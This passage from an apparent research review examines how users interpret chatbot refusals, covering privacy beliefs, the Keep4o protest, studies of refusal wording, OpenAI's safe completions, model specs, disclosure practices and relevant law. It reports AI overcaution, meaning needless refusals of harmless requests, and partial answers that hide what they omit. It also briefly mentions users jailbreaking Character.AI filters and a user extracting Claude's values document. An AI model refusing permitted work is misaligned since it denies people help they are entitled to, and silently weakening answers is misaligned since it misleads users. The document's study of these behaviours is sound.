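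That omission is the important mistake, because a company that runs a chatbot can receive whatever people type into it. It coincided with a large difference in privacy concerns. 20 of the 21 had concerns about Gemini, but 16 had none about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Expedia logo reassured people by showing them a familiar company and a simple route for their data. They consider all four pictures incomplete or inaccurate.

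Some of the difference in worry may have been reasonable. ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's site to finish the booking, whereas Gemini appeared to complete it within the chat. Several participants also already distrusted Google. The study shows that people can feel safe for a bad reason, but that reason may not explain all of their confidence.

The second study concerned more sensitive information. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). Seven believed that health regulations such as HIPAA protected their conversations. HIPAA is an American law that restricts what certain healthcare providers, and companies working for them, can do with patients' information, but it does not cover most chatbot services.

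One man came to this belief by reasoning that a chatbot with access to so much research must also have access to "the same procedures and laws". A woman remembered signing confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms of service contained something similar. Both compared the chatbot to something familiar, as people also do when they explain refusals.

Others were unsure. Seventeen of the 21 had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they wrote, and 13 never read privacy policies. Some thought their lives were too dull to interest anyone. Ten took precautions, such as leaving out names or presenting their problems as those of a character in a book.

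Kwesi and colleagues report that none of the 21 users in their study wanted to stop using their chatbot, even though 13 feared that their conversations could reach employers, insurers or other outsiders. About half said they could not afford professional help or could not get it for other reasons. A provider that looked only at continued use would wrongly conclude that these users were comfortable with how it handled their data.

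Neither study included questions about refusals, so neither can show that refusals create or correct these beliefs. A chatbot that declines to reveal somebody's phone number might give users the impression that it guards their own secrets too, but this is untested. The only direct evidence, from one person, points the other way. The man who received a warning about medical advice after mentioning alcohol told Tang and colleagues that such a response made him unsure how the chatbot would use what he had said, because it no longer seemed to be on his side. The friendly conversation had not raised these doubts about privacy before the refusal.

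### Do refusals drive users away?

Frustrated users can either leave or stay and complain, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Research on chatbots has recorded many complaints but very few users leaving, partly because people who leave are hard to find.

The best-documented case of a user leaving a chatbot in the mental health study is the woman who called open refusals "corporate". She turned from ChatGPT to Gemini, which she said could not go as deep as she wanted but "could guide me somehow". Her explanation fits the switch well, since someone who blames one company's values has a reason to try another company's product. But she might have switched just because she wanted an answer, whatever she believed about the refusals.

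Other users in the same study kept using chatbots. The man who had felt rejected by ChatGPT came to accept its advice to seek professional help, but he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another man came to see the refusal as a machine trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". A woman who used chatbots to save energy because of a disability had felt ashamed when ChatGPT refused her, but she had few alternatives and said that without it she would be "more alone and more sad".

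Tang and colleagues also asked their 53 survey respondents to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for the effect within the same day and 4.07 for the effect over days, weeks or longer. This may be because the hurt fades while the benefit lasts, but respondents were judging written examples, and nobody tracked the users in them for weeks.

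Complaints about Character.AI show how frustration, jailbreaking and heavy use can occur together. The service lets people create characters and chat with them, often for romantic role play or storytelling. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,078 posts from Reddit communities of its users. Many posters complained about filters that blocked sexual or romantic content, sometimes halfway through a response. Some asked for ways round the filters, and others showed off their successes. Jailbreaking gave people a way to stay on the service and keep the characters they liked.

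Users in these posts also generally held the folk theory that stricter filtering had made the characters duller and less creative. One user said that a favourite character had become passive and forgetful, and that they now got bored after a few messages and went on social media instead. Kieserman and colleagues did not test whether filtering caused these changes, which could also have come from a change of model or a limit on how much of the conversation the character could use.

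Their warning that tighter restrictions may push people towards less regulated services is a sensible inference from this frustration, since similar services exist and the demand is obvious, but they did not count anyone who moved. The same posts also contain reasons to doubt it. Some users wanted to spend less time on Character.AI and could not, and several posted screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day. Others complained of too much sexual content, including one who found a character's coercive behaviour distressing, so loosening the filters might keep some people but drive away others.

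A provider could use its own records to find out whether refusals affect continued use. It could randomly give some users a less sensitive filter for harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, then compare how many people in each group are still active a month later. Without random assignment, refusals could appear to make users more loyal, because people who use a chatbot every day meet more refusals than people who open it once a month and are also less likely to leave.

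If 5% of users normally leave in a month and the stricter filter raises that to 6%, the provider would need about 8,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also survey some of those who left, because account closures alone don't show whether people blamed censorship, found a cheaper service or lost interest.

### What the Keep4o posts can show

The Keep4o movement, which campaigned on X, was protesting mainly about the loss of GPT-4o, so its complaints are only indirect evidence about refusals. But the dispute was also about the safety router.

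Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then brought it back. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion. About 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, such as running a creative business. Each figure includes the 6% of posts that did both.

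A third complaint was that OpenAI had taken away users' choice. One person called choosing whom to talk to "a basic right". Lai argues that this loss of choice turned private grief into a collective protest about users' rights. Lai's evidence is that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to use the language of rights. This is weak evidence of cause because the two kinds of language are closely related and appear in the same post, so Lai treats the result as an association.

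Wu followed the movement for longer, using GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 original posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with about two weeks' notice, the model had been available there for 641 days, 451 of them as the default, and people had built habits around it. Their reasons for wanting to keep it included the relationship they had formed with it over long use, doubts that the replacements were adequate, and objections to how OpenAI had made the decision. Users could object to the decision whether or not the newer models really had less empathy.

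Neither collection can show how common these views were among ChatGPT users, mainly because searching for #keep4o finds people who wanted to keep GPT-4o and misses those who preferred GPT-5, did not notice the change, or minded but never posted. The search also tends to miss people who quietly moved to another service, so it is a particularly bad way to measure disengagement.

The number of posts is a poor guide to how many users were upset. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. About 400 accounts would appear under the hashtag if 10,000 users were upset and 4% of them posted, but also if a million were upset and 0.04% posted.

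Percentages within the collection are no more reliable. The 381 accounts posted nearly four times each on average, so a few very active people could account for much of any theme. Lai also kept posts from organisations and automated accounts. Attachment appeared in twice as many posts as practical dependence, but people who feel they have lost a friend may post more than people who have lost a tool. Some of them may also have exaggerated their grief for an audience.

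Wu's much larger collection gives a more precise picture of what people wrote under the hashtag, but not of everyone else. X's search can also miss posts, and it cannot find those that users have deleted or made private.

The posts are still good evidence of these complaints and of the reasons people gave for them. To find out how many users shared the complaints, a researcher would have to survey a random sample of people who had used GPT-4o, including some who had since left ChatGPT, and ask about the change without mentioning the campaign.

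## Wording a refusal

The wording of a refusal is often the only clue a user has to its cause. It can suggest that the chatbot is following a rule, has malfunctioned, lacks the necessary knowledge or suspects the user of something, whether or not that is the real reason.

### One request, five responses

"What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" is one of the 20 requests that Zheng and colleagues used in their study of refusals. Someone might ask it after losing messages from a relative, or because they want to read a partner's private conversations. The chatbot gets the same words either way. Zheng and colleagues distinguish five styles of response, which for this request might look like this:

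| Style | Example | What a user might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." | Almost anything, including a rule, a fault or a lack of knowledge |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help with that, because recovering messages could expose someone's private conversations." | The chatbot thinks I'm spying on somebody |
| Redirection | "I can't explain how to recover deleted messages, but I can show you how to set up backups so you don't lose any in future." | The topic is off limits, or the chatbot doesn't know how to do it |
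| Partial compliance | "It's sometimes possible to get messages back. It depends on the phone, how much time has passed and whether you have a backup." | That's all there is to know, or I should have asked a more specific question |
| Full answer | "On an iPhone, look in the Recently Deleted folder in Messages, which keeps texts for about 30 days. If they aren't there, restore a backup from before you deleted them." | Nothing needs explaining |

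The conclusions in the last column are guesses, because none of the studies of these styles included a question about what caused the response. But they suggest different next steps for the user. Someone who feels accused might explain that the phone is theirs, while someone who thinks the chatbot lacks the knowledge might try a search engine.

Partial compliance differs from the other kinds of refusal because a user who doesn't notice the omission has no reason to form a theory about the chatbot. That user may still form a false belief about phones, such as that the messages are probably gone.

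### How people rated the five styles

In Zheng and colleagues' study, 480 participants each read eight requests and the responses to them, which gave 3,840 evaluations. Each request came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For the request about deleted messages, the benign motive was to help a relative recover family photos and messages, and the malicious one was to expose someone else's private conversations.

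Half the participants saw full answers to the benign requests and one of the other four styles for each malicious request. The other half saw the reverse. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including how satisfied they were and how ethically appropriate it was. Adding up the coefficients in the paper gives these approximate averages:

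| Style | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Ethical appropriateness, benign motive | Ethical appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

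Zheng and colleagues also found that the style of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness (eta squared, η² = 0.219), while the motive accounted for 0.04% (η² = 0.0004).

The averages show that people care a little about why someone makes a request. A malicious motive made a direct refusal seem more appropriate (4.1 against 3.1) and a full answer slightly less so (5.8 against 6.1). Pooling all the responses nearly cancels out these opposite effects, and the figure of 0.0004 measures only what is left.

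The paper also reports that people with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than people with a benign one, but the averages for direct refusals show the opposite. The researchers based their conclusion on individual terms in a regression that included the response's style, the user's motive and whether the response suited the motive. In this design the first two determine the third, so the regression can't separate their effects, and only the averages are meaningful.

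Even so, participants thought it more appropriate to answer a malicious request in full than to refuse it. The requests included ordinary questions such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" Refusing to explain vaccines looks absurd even if the person asking plans to write a misleading speech about them. The result might not hold for requests where a full answer could do real damage.

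The study's best-known finding is that partial compliance more than halved negative perceptions, meaning the size of the average reaction rather than the number of people who reacted badly. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points on average, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41 points, about 41% as much. Frustration rose by 2.85 points after a direct refusal and by 1.11 after partial compliance.

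Participants probably liked partial compliance partly because they didn't notice it. They rated its compliance with the request only 1.3 points below that of a full answer, compared with 4.2 points below for a direct refusal. They also rated it about as transparent as a refusal with a reason (4.41 against 4.25), although by definition it doesn't disclose that anything was left out. The transparency ratings measure how open a response seems, not whether it is honest to withhold information this way.

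An earlier study, *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), reached similar conclusions about short refusals. It compared four styles: a brief denial with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one and one that diverted the user to something else. One experiment tested requests beyond the chatbot's technical abilities, and another tested requests its policies ruled out. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting one.

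Redirection did less well in Zheng and colleagues' study, where it scored about the same for satisfaction as a refusal with a reason. The quality of the alternative may explain this, since an offer to set up backups does little for someone who has already lost their messages.

### What models did and what their training rewarded

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether chatbots used the style people preferred. They sent nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their own ambiguous requests and 440 others that looked harmful but could be innocent in context. The models used partial compliance less often than the other ways of withholding an answer. The GPT-4 models refused directly more often than the others, while Claude tended to redirect.

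The reward models that developers use in training may be part of the explanation. The researchers had six of them, including GPT-4o as a judge, score all five styles. Partial compliance often scored lowest, and several of the models ranked direct refusals first when the user's motive was malicious. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid partial compliance, which people in the study preferred to every other style except a full answer.

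Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance, but a low score may be sensible. A deliberately vague explanation of how vaccines work is a poor answer to a harmless question, and rewarding it could teach a chatbot to be needlessly vague. The researchers tested openly available reward models, and those that large companies use privately may behave differently.

The experiment with people has other limits. Participants were role-playing, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in role. None of them had lost any messages, so none found out that the vague answer was useless. They also couldn't reply, which is when a real user would probably discover that something was missing. All of them lived in the United States.

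Most importantly for folk theories, the researchers didn't measure what participants believed had caused each response. It would have helped to ask participants "Did the chatbot leave anything out?" and, if they said yes, "Why do you think it did that?"

### How wording can blame the user

The reason given in a refusal also suggests who is responsible for it. Li and colleagues base their classification of refusals on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. They separate reasons by where each one places responsibility. For the request about deleted messages, the alternatives might be:

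- **Inability:** "I have no way of knowing whose phone this is." The limitation belongs to the chatbot.
- **Policy:** "My guidelines don't allow me to explain how to recover messages." The responsibility lies with whoever wrote the guidelines.
- **Ethics:** "Reading other people's messages is a serious violation of their privacy." The problem is what the user wants to do.

All three could follow the same decision by the same system, but the user who reads the third has been told off for something they may never have considered.

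Ethics was the reason given in 70% of the refusals Li and colleagues collected, compared with 6% for policy and 1% for inability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. If users take these reasons at face value, they will rarely suspect that a company rule or a technical limit was involved.

*'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (Zappavigna, 2025) describes how this moral tone builds up within a refusal. The chatbots it analyses tended to apologize first and then tell the user what is "important" and "not appropriate". An apology normally implies that the speaker is at fault, but these refusals end by implying that the user is.

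Newer models often leave out the apology. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Other signs of warmth did not consistently replace the apologies. Across all 16 models, no refusal included a hedge such as "I'm not sure I can", and 90% declined outright instead of leaving the user to infer the refusal. This helps users recognise that the chatbot has refused, but it doesn't make the cause any clearer.

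Even sympathetic wording can imply that something is wrong with the user. When asked how to injure someone with a knife, one model suggested that the user speak to a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such responses treat the request as a symptom, which users may find as judgemental as open criticism. The suggestion may be right for someone who is at risk of hurting people, but a novelist researching a scene would probably find it insulting.

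The researchers were more worried about refusals on self-harm. These were the most caring in the collection, but about 40% still described the request as wrong. People who want to hurt themselves often already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

The prompts in this study were harmful, so an ethical objection was often accurate, but the same objection is a false accusation when a chatbot refuses a harmless request. Li and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so they don't know how many users felt blamed. An experiment could test this by attaching each of the three reasons above to the same refusal and asking people who or what was responsible.

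### From hard refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle risky requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company had previously trained them either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made the models sensitive to superficial wording. In the paper's example, two requests asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

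The replacement, called safe completion, judges the response instead of the user. It has two stages. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, general guidance when details would be dangerous, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and alternatives when even general guidance would be unsafe. It then has the model produce its own responses and scores each one with the formula

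reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request is perfectly helpful but seriously violates the safety policy. It scores 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, because it is safe but nearly useless. General advice with a good alternative might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

A weakness of the formula is that a useful answer that slightly breaks the policy might score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is higher than the score for a bare refusal. Safe completion therefore depends on the model finding something both safe and helpful to write.

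Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the versions' responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They rated the two about equally safe. In automated tests, the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor.

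These reviewers were judging other people's prompts, and the researchers did not ask them what had caused each response, so the results are weak evidence about users' theories. The wording of the responses is more informative. When GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, received the engineering version of the firework request, it stated which details it wouldn't provide and that they could enable harm. It then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A user who read this would have a fairly good idea of what the model had withheld and why.

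But safe completion doesn't guarantee such openness. The reward counts a clear, well-reasoned refusal as helpful, but the published method doesn't separately penalize a partial answer that hides what it leaves out. Some safe completions may therefore look just like the partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' study. As these responses replace open refusals, users may complain less about refusals but also know less about what the chatbot is withholding.

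In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. An automated judge rated 58% of responses unsafe when the model answered an ambiguous request with general information on the same topic, and 19% when the model instead turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. A general answer can still reveal a weak point or a useful method. However, the models chose how to respond, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the requests. The judge's harm ratings also differed more from people's ratings on ambiguous requests than on clear ones.

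Uppaal and colleagues also wrote each ambiguous request in five ways. On average, a model responded safely to some wordings and unsafely to others for 25% of requests. Chance may account for some of these differences, but wording still matters under safe completion, so users who believe that rephrasing can change the response will sometimes be right.

Partial help is also no longer rare, at least in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 leading models on biology requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Nine refused fewer than half of the requests and partly helped with at least 10%. A count of refusals would miss these partial answers. Unlike the vague responses in Zheng and colleagues' study, they could combine an explicit warning about the risk with substantive instructions.

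*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity so that it still refuses openly but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative. OpenAI has continued with safe completions. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is better than its predecessor at both responding safely to harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI can also make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could therefore send identical messages and get different responses because of a flag that neither can see.

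### Choices for the writer

Whoever words a refusal may be writing a system prompt, training examples or a fixed notice for a filter. They should first check whether the chatbot needs to refuse at all. Even the best-liked alternative in Zheng and colleagues' study scored well below a full answer, and the request about deleted messages has an ordinary answer that most people could find in a phone's help pages.

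A filter notice can reliably name the cause of a refusal, but a model usually can't, so its instructions should not encourage it to invent one. The model can still describe the boundary, for example by saying that it doesn't help people read messages on someone else's phone. This tells the user what would and wouldn't be acceptable without making a claim about what caused the refusal. Giving a reason did little for satisfaction when people were refused several times, so it doesn't make up for frequent refusals.

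The next choice is whether to admit that the chatbot may have misread the request. "I may have misunderstood" allows for an innocent user and invites them to clarify, whereas "I can't help you spy on people" assumes bad intent. No study here has tested such an admission. It also invites someone with bad intentions to make up a better story. It makes most sense when extra context would change the answer. If a firm rule forbids the topic, the admission is misleading and will lead the user to reword a request that can never succeed.

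An alternative is worth offering only if it serves the user's likely purpose. In Li and colleagues' collection, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else, and 39% provided some substitute help. Providing the help is usually better than just offering it, because the user can immediately see whether it is useful. Uppaal and colleagues' results suggest that the alternative should be a concrete, safer task rather than a vaguer version of the original answer.

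Finally, the writer has to leave out details that would help someone misuse the chatbot. Naming the general subject of a rule is usually harmless, but naming the exact phrase that triggered a filter shows an attacker what to change. GPT-5's response to the firework request handled this reasonably well, because the details it listed as off limits were ones the user had already asked for. OpenAI's high-risk flag is a harder case. Telling a user about it could help a dangerous person avoid detection, but staying silent leaves an innocent user unable to understand why the chatbot has become so cautious.

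For the deleted messages, a writer who wanted to rule out snooping could combine these points by writing, "If these are your own messages, check the deleted folder in your messaging app, then look for a backup. I can't help with getting into someone else's phone." Putting the second sentence first would give the same information, but the response would open by treating the user as a suspect.

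## Telling users about rules, filters and model changes

A refusal is only a sentence or two long, and the model that writes it may lack information about the cause. Providers can explain more elsewhere, such as in published rules, on-screen notices and announcements of changes. Researchers have hardly begun to measure how these disclosures affect users' explanations of refusals, so the second column below lists possibilities rather than findings.

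| Disclosure | False belief it could correct | What it leaves hidden | What it might give to people seeking misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | The company bans the whole subject | Whether the model followed the rules this time | Examples of which requests get through |
| Published system prompts | A secret instruction caused the refusal | Trained tendencies, filters and other companies' prompts | Exact wording to argue against |
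| Notices that another model is answering | The model I chose has turned cold | The passage that triggered the switch | Confirmation that the system flagged a message |
| Release notes | My new wording got round the refusal | Small changes, and which users they reached | A hint that old methods are worth trying again |
| Retirement notices | The missing model is a fault | How the replacement's refusals will differ | Very little |
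| Appeals | The refusal is deliberate and final | How the filter reached its decision | A way to find the boundary by repeated testing |

### What models are supposed to tell users when they decline

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both companies revise these documents, so anyone quoting them should give the version's date.

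Under the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, a model that can't answer fully without breaking a rule should usually "briefly explain why it cannot provide a full answer" and then help as far as it safely can. If the user openly states an illegal purpose, a plain refusal is enough. The response should never be preachy. In one example, "I can't help with racist jokes" is an acceptable start, while a reply about treating everyone with kindness is a violation.

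The same version tells models never to ask what a user intends when deciding whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume the best and help. For example, it should give the formula to someone who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, but refuse if they add that they want to build one. A refusal that invites the user to explain their purpose would fit badly with this rule, even though it might help a user whose request the model had misread.

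Anthropic's constitution requires less explanation. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes its rule that Claude need not give reasons for declining but "should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". The version Anthropic released in January 2026 also treats it as dishonest to give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending it is complete, which would rule out undisclosed partial compliance.

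OpenAI's 2025 rule would be more useful to someone deciding what to do next, if the reason the model gives is right. But models are unreliable at explaining their own behaviour, and Anthropic's rule lets Claude avoid making up a reason, though a user who gets no reason has to guess. Neither rule requires the model to identify which part of the system caused the refusal. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, models should also avoid commenting on themselves when they refuse, so a model that followed it would name the forbidden subject without explaining who had forbidden it.

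OpenAI also made its refusal rule a "guideline", the weakest of its five levels of authority, so developers could override it. A stricter rule, which developers could not turn off, required any response that left out content because of local law to state what type of information was missing and why. A user who read such a notice would have less reason to think the model was expressing OpenAI's own political views.

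The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The update dropped most of the detailed style guidance, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the changes. The 2025 rule on refusals appeared among guidance on tone, formatting and length, so it may no longer be current policy and needs checking against the new text before it is cited as such.

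Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the "red-line principles" unchanged. In the 2025 text, these include a promise that people using OpenAI's own products will have transparency into "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". OpenAI also promises further disclosure when hidden system messages or local laws significantly change that behaviour. It encourages but does not require other companies that build on its models to do the same.

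The 2026 version also covers information from earlier conversations, a cause of refusals that users may find particularly hard to detect. KIberblick reports that models should fully and accurately answer questions about how they used such information, and should not claim to have forgotten something unless they know they have. A user who suspects that an old conversation is making ChatGPT cautious could ask about it, but the answer would be weak evidence because the rule sets a goal that the model may not be able to meet.

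### What published rules can and cannot tell users

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents tests that measure how well they follow it. Published rules can help users even when models follow them imperfectly, because someone who gets a refusal that contradicts the rules has good reason to think it is a mistake rather than company policy, and to report it.

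According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a core reason for having the Spec is to help more people understand and shape AI. But documents like this are long, and the rules are less useful to people who never read them. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts Anthropic's at over 35,000 tokens, or roughly 26,000 words. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* includes the criticism that Anthropic should have written a more accessible version if it thought the public would struggle with this one. A page of examples on the subjects people most often ask about would probably correct more mistaken beliefs than the full document.

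Examples can also help people who want to misuse a model. The 2025 Model Spec says that models may give information in one context that they would refuse in another. In its example, a model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. This corrects the belief that the word "shoplifting" triggers a refusal, but it also shows a thief that posing as a shop owner may work. OpenAI accepts the risk because withholding everything that someone could misuse would be impractical. It treats such deception as a breach of its usage policies and can take action against the user's account.

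Keeping the rules secret may not prevent this anyway, because a determined person could still extract them. Willison recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training and later published it as the constitution, but most users didn't know it existed when Weiss extracted it.

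### Publishing system prompts

A published system prompt lets users check a specific suspicion. If someone thinks Anthropic has told Claude to avoid discussing its prices, they can read the instruction and the reason for it. If they suspect a ban on some political subject and the prompt doesn't contain one, they can largely rule out the prompt as the cause of a refusal in Anthropic's own app, though training or a filter could still be the cause.

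The published prompt doesn't help users understand a shop's chatbot that runs on the same model, because the shop writes its own instructions. According to the 2025 Model Spec, developers such as the shop may also be unaware of system messages that OpenAI adds.

A shop may have good reasons to keep its full prompt private. The prompt might mention unannounced products, for example, or how large a discount the shop will offer. The shop could still display a notice such as "This assistant only discusses orders and deliveries." That would stop customers from concluding that the underlying model refuses to discuss politics, and would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution states that, regardless of operator instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere.

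### Announcing changes

Anthropic labels answers from a replacement model. For the router it introduced in 2025, OpenAI instead said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, and it repeated this in October that year. This helps only people who already suspect a switch. Others may conclude that the model they chose now responds differently.

Even when a label names the model, users may not know why it changed, because systems also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models and moved existing conversations to their successors. A week later, it introduced GPT-5.4 mini as a fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The fallback did not appear in the model menu. A user who saw an unfamiliar model that month might have suspected a safety router when the cause was a retirement or a usage limit.

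Release notes can settle such questions if they are prompt and specific, but OpenAI's have sometimes been neither. The notes have no entry for 10 January 2026, when the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time, and describe the change only in an entry dated 4 February, 25 days later. Until then, a user who noticed the difference and checked the notes would have found nothing to confirm it.

The note for GPT-5.3 Instant, dated 3 March 2026, promises fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. That might mean fewer refusals, but a user who now got an answer to a previously refused question could not tell whether the update was responsible. Anthropic's announcement about its biology filter was much better because it named the subject and gave the size of the reduction in blocked requests. It also told people who wanted to misuse the model that the filter had loosened, but not which requests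 would now get through.

OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. Wu compares retiring a chatbot model with removing an interface that other software depends on. Researchers who study such removals recommend marking the old version as outdated first, warning developers in good time and telling them what to use instead. Chatbot users also need time to save their work and try the replacement.

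Longer notice would not have satisfied everyone who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, since some objected to the decision itself. But a provider could tell users more about what will change. It could send the same few hundred borderline requests to the old and new models several times and publish how their responses differ by subject. A novelist could then learn that the new model refuses violent scenes more often before running into a refusal halfway through a chapter.

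### Evidence from Reddit

The closest field evidence on whether explanations change behaviour comes from social media. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Reddit's moderators, mostly volunteers, remove posts that break a community's rules, often using bots, and only some explain why. The researchers compared how users behaved after explained and unexplained removals, using statistical models to adjust for other differences.

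Users who were told why a post was removed had lower odds of having a later post removed. Many of the explanations taught users what the community expected. Explanations from human moderators did not reduce later removals significantly more than those from bots, which is encouraging for anyone who has to explain many decisions.

The researchers did not randomly assign explanations. Moderators who explain removals may also run friendlier communities or write clearer rules, and either could reduce later removals. The study also measured behaviour, so it can't show what users believed. A related survey by Jhaver and colleagues, *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (2019), came closer to measuring beliefs by questioning 907 Reddit users soon after a removal. It found that 37% did not understand why the removal had happened. Those who had read the rules or received an explanation were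 more likely to consider it fair.

The result about bots suggests that a standard notice from a chatbot can also be worth sending, even if no person writes it. But a Reddit moderator who removes a post usually knows which rule it broke, while a chatbot explaining its refusal may be guessing. A confident wrong explanation could teach the user a false theory.

A drop in refusals is also harder to interpret than a drop in removals on Reddit, where fewer removals generally mean that people are posting what the community wants. If a chatbot provider starts explaining refusals and the average user goes from ten refusals a month to six, people may have learned the rules, but they may also have learned to disguise their requests or stopped asking about certain subjects. And if most of the original refusals were over-refusals, there was no useful rule to learn. To find out what changed, the provider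 would need to compare what people asked before and after, and interview some of them.

An explanation is also little use to someone whose request was harmless. That person needs a way to appeal and get the decision reversed. No provider could have staff review every refusal, but it could recheck appealed requests with a slower, more accurate filter and send a sample of disputed cases to people. It could reply simply "We've reversed this" or "This block was correct", with the general rule. To stop attackers from using appeals to work out what the filter blocks, the provider could limit the number of appeals per account and withhold the score or phrase behind each decision.

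### What the law requires

None of the laws below requires a chatbot to explain an ordinary refusal. They cover related matters, such as whether users know they are talking to a machine and what a company must tell users when it removes their content.

| Law | In effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious |
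| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | 17 February 2024 | Hosting services must give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account for being illegal or breaking their terms |
| EU Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | 1 January 2022 | Traders must tell consumers about certain changes to a digital service, in advance if the change causes them more than minor harm |
| New York General Business Law, Sections 1701 and 1702 | 5 November 2025 | Companion chatbots need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users that they are not human |
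| California Business and Professions Code, Section 22602 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots need a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and operators must publish details of it |

The Digital Omnibus, an EU law in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act. It did not change the date for Article 50(1), but it gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires them to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Neither provision requires providers to tell users why a chatbot refused or which model answered.

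Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right to an explanation, but only for decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on a high-risk system, such as one used to select job applicants. It would not cover a chatbot's refusal to summarise a magazine article. The amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

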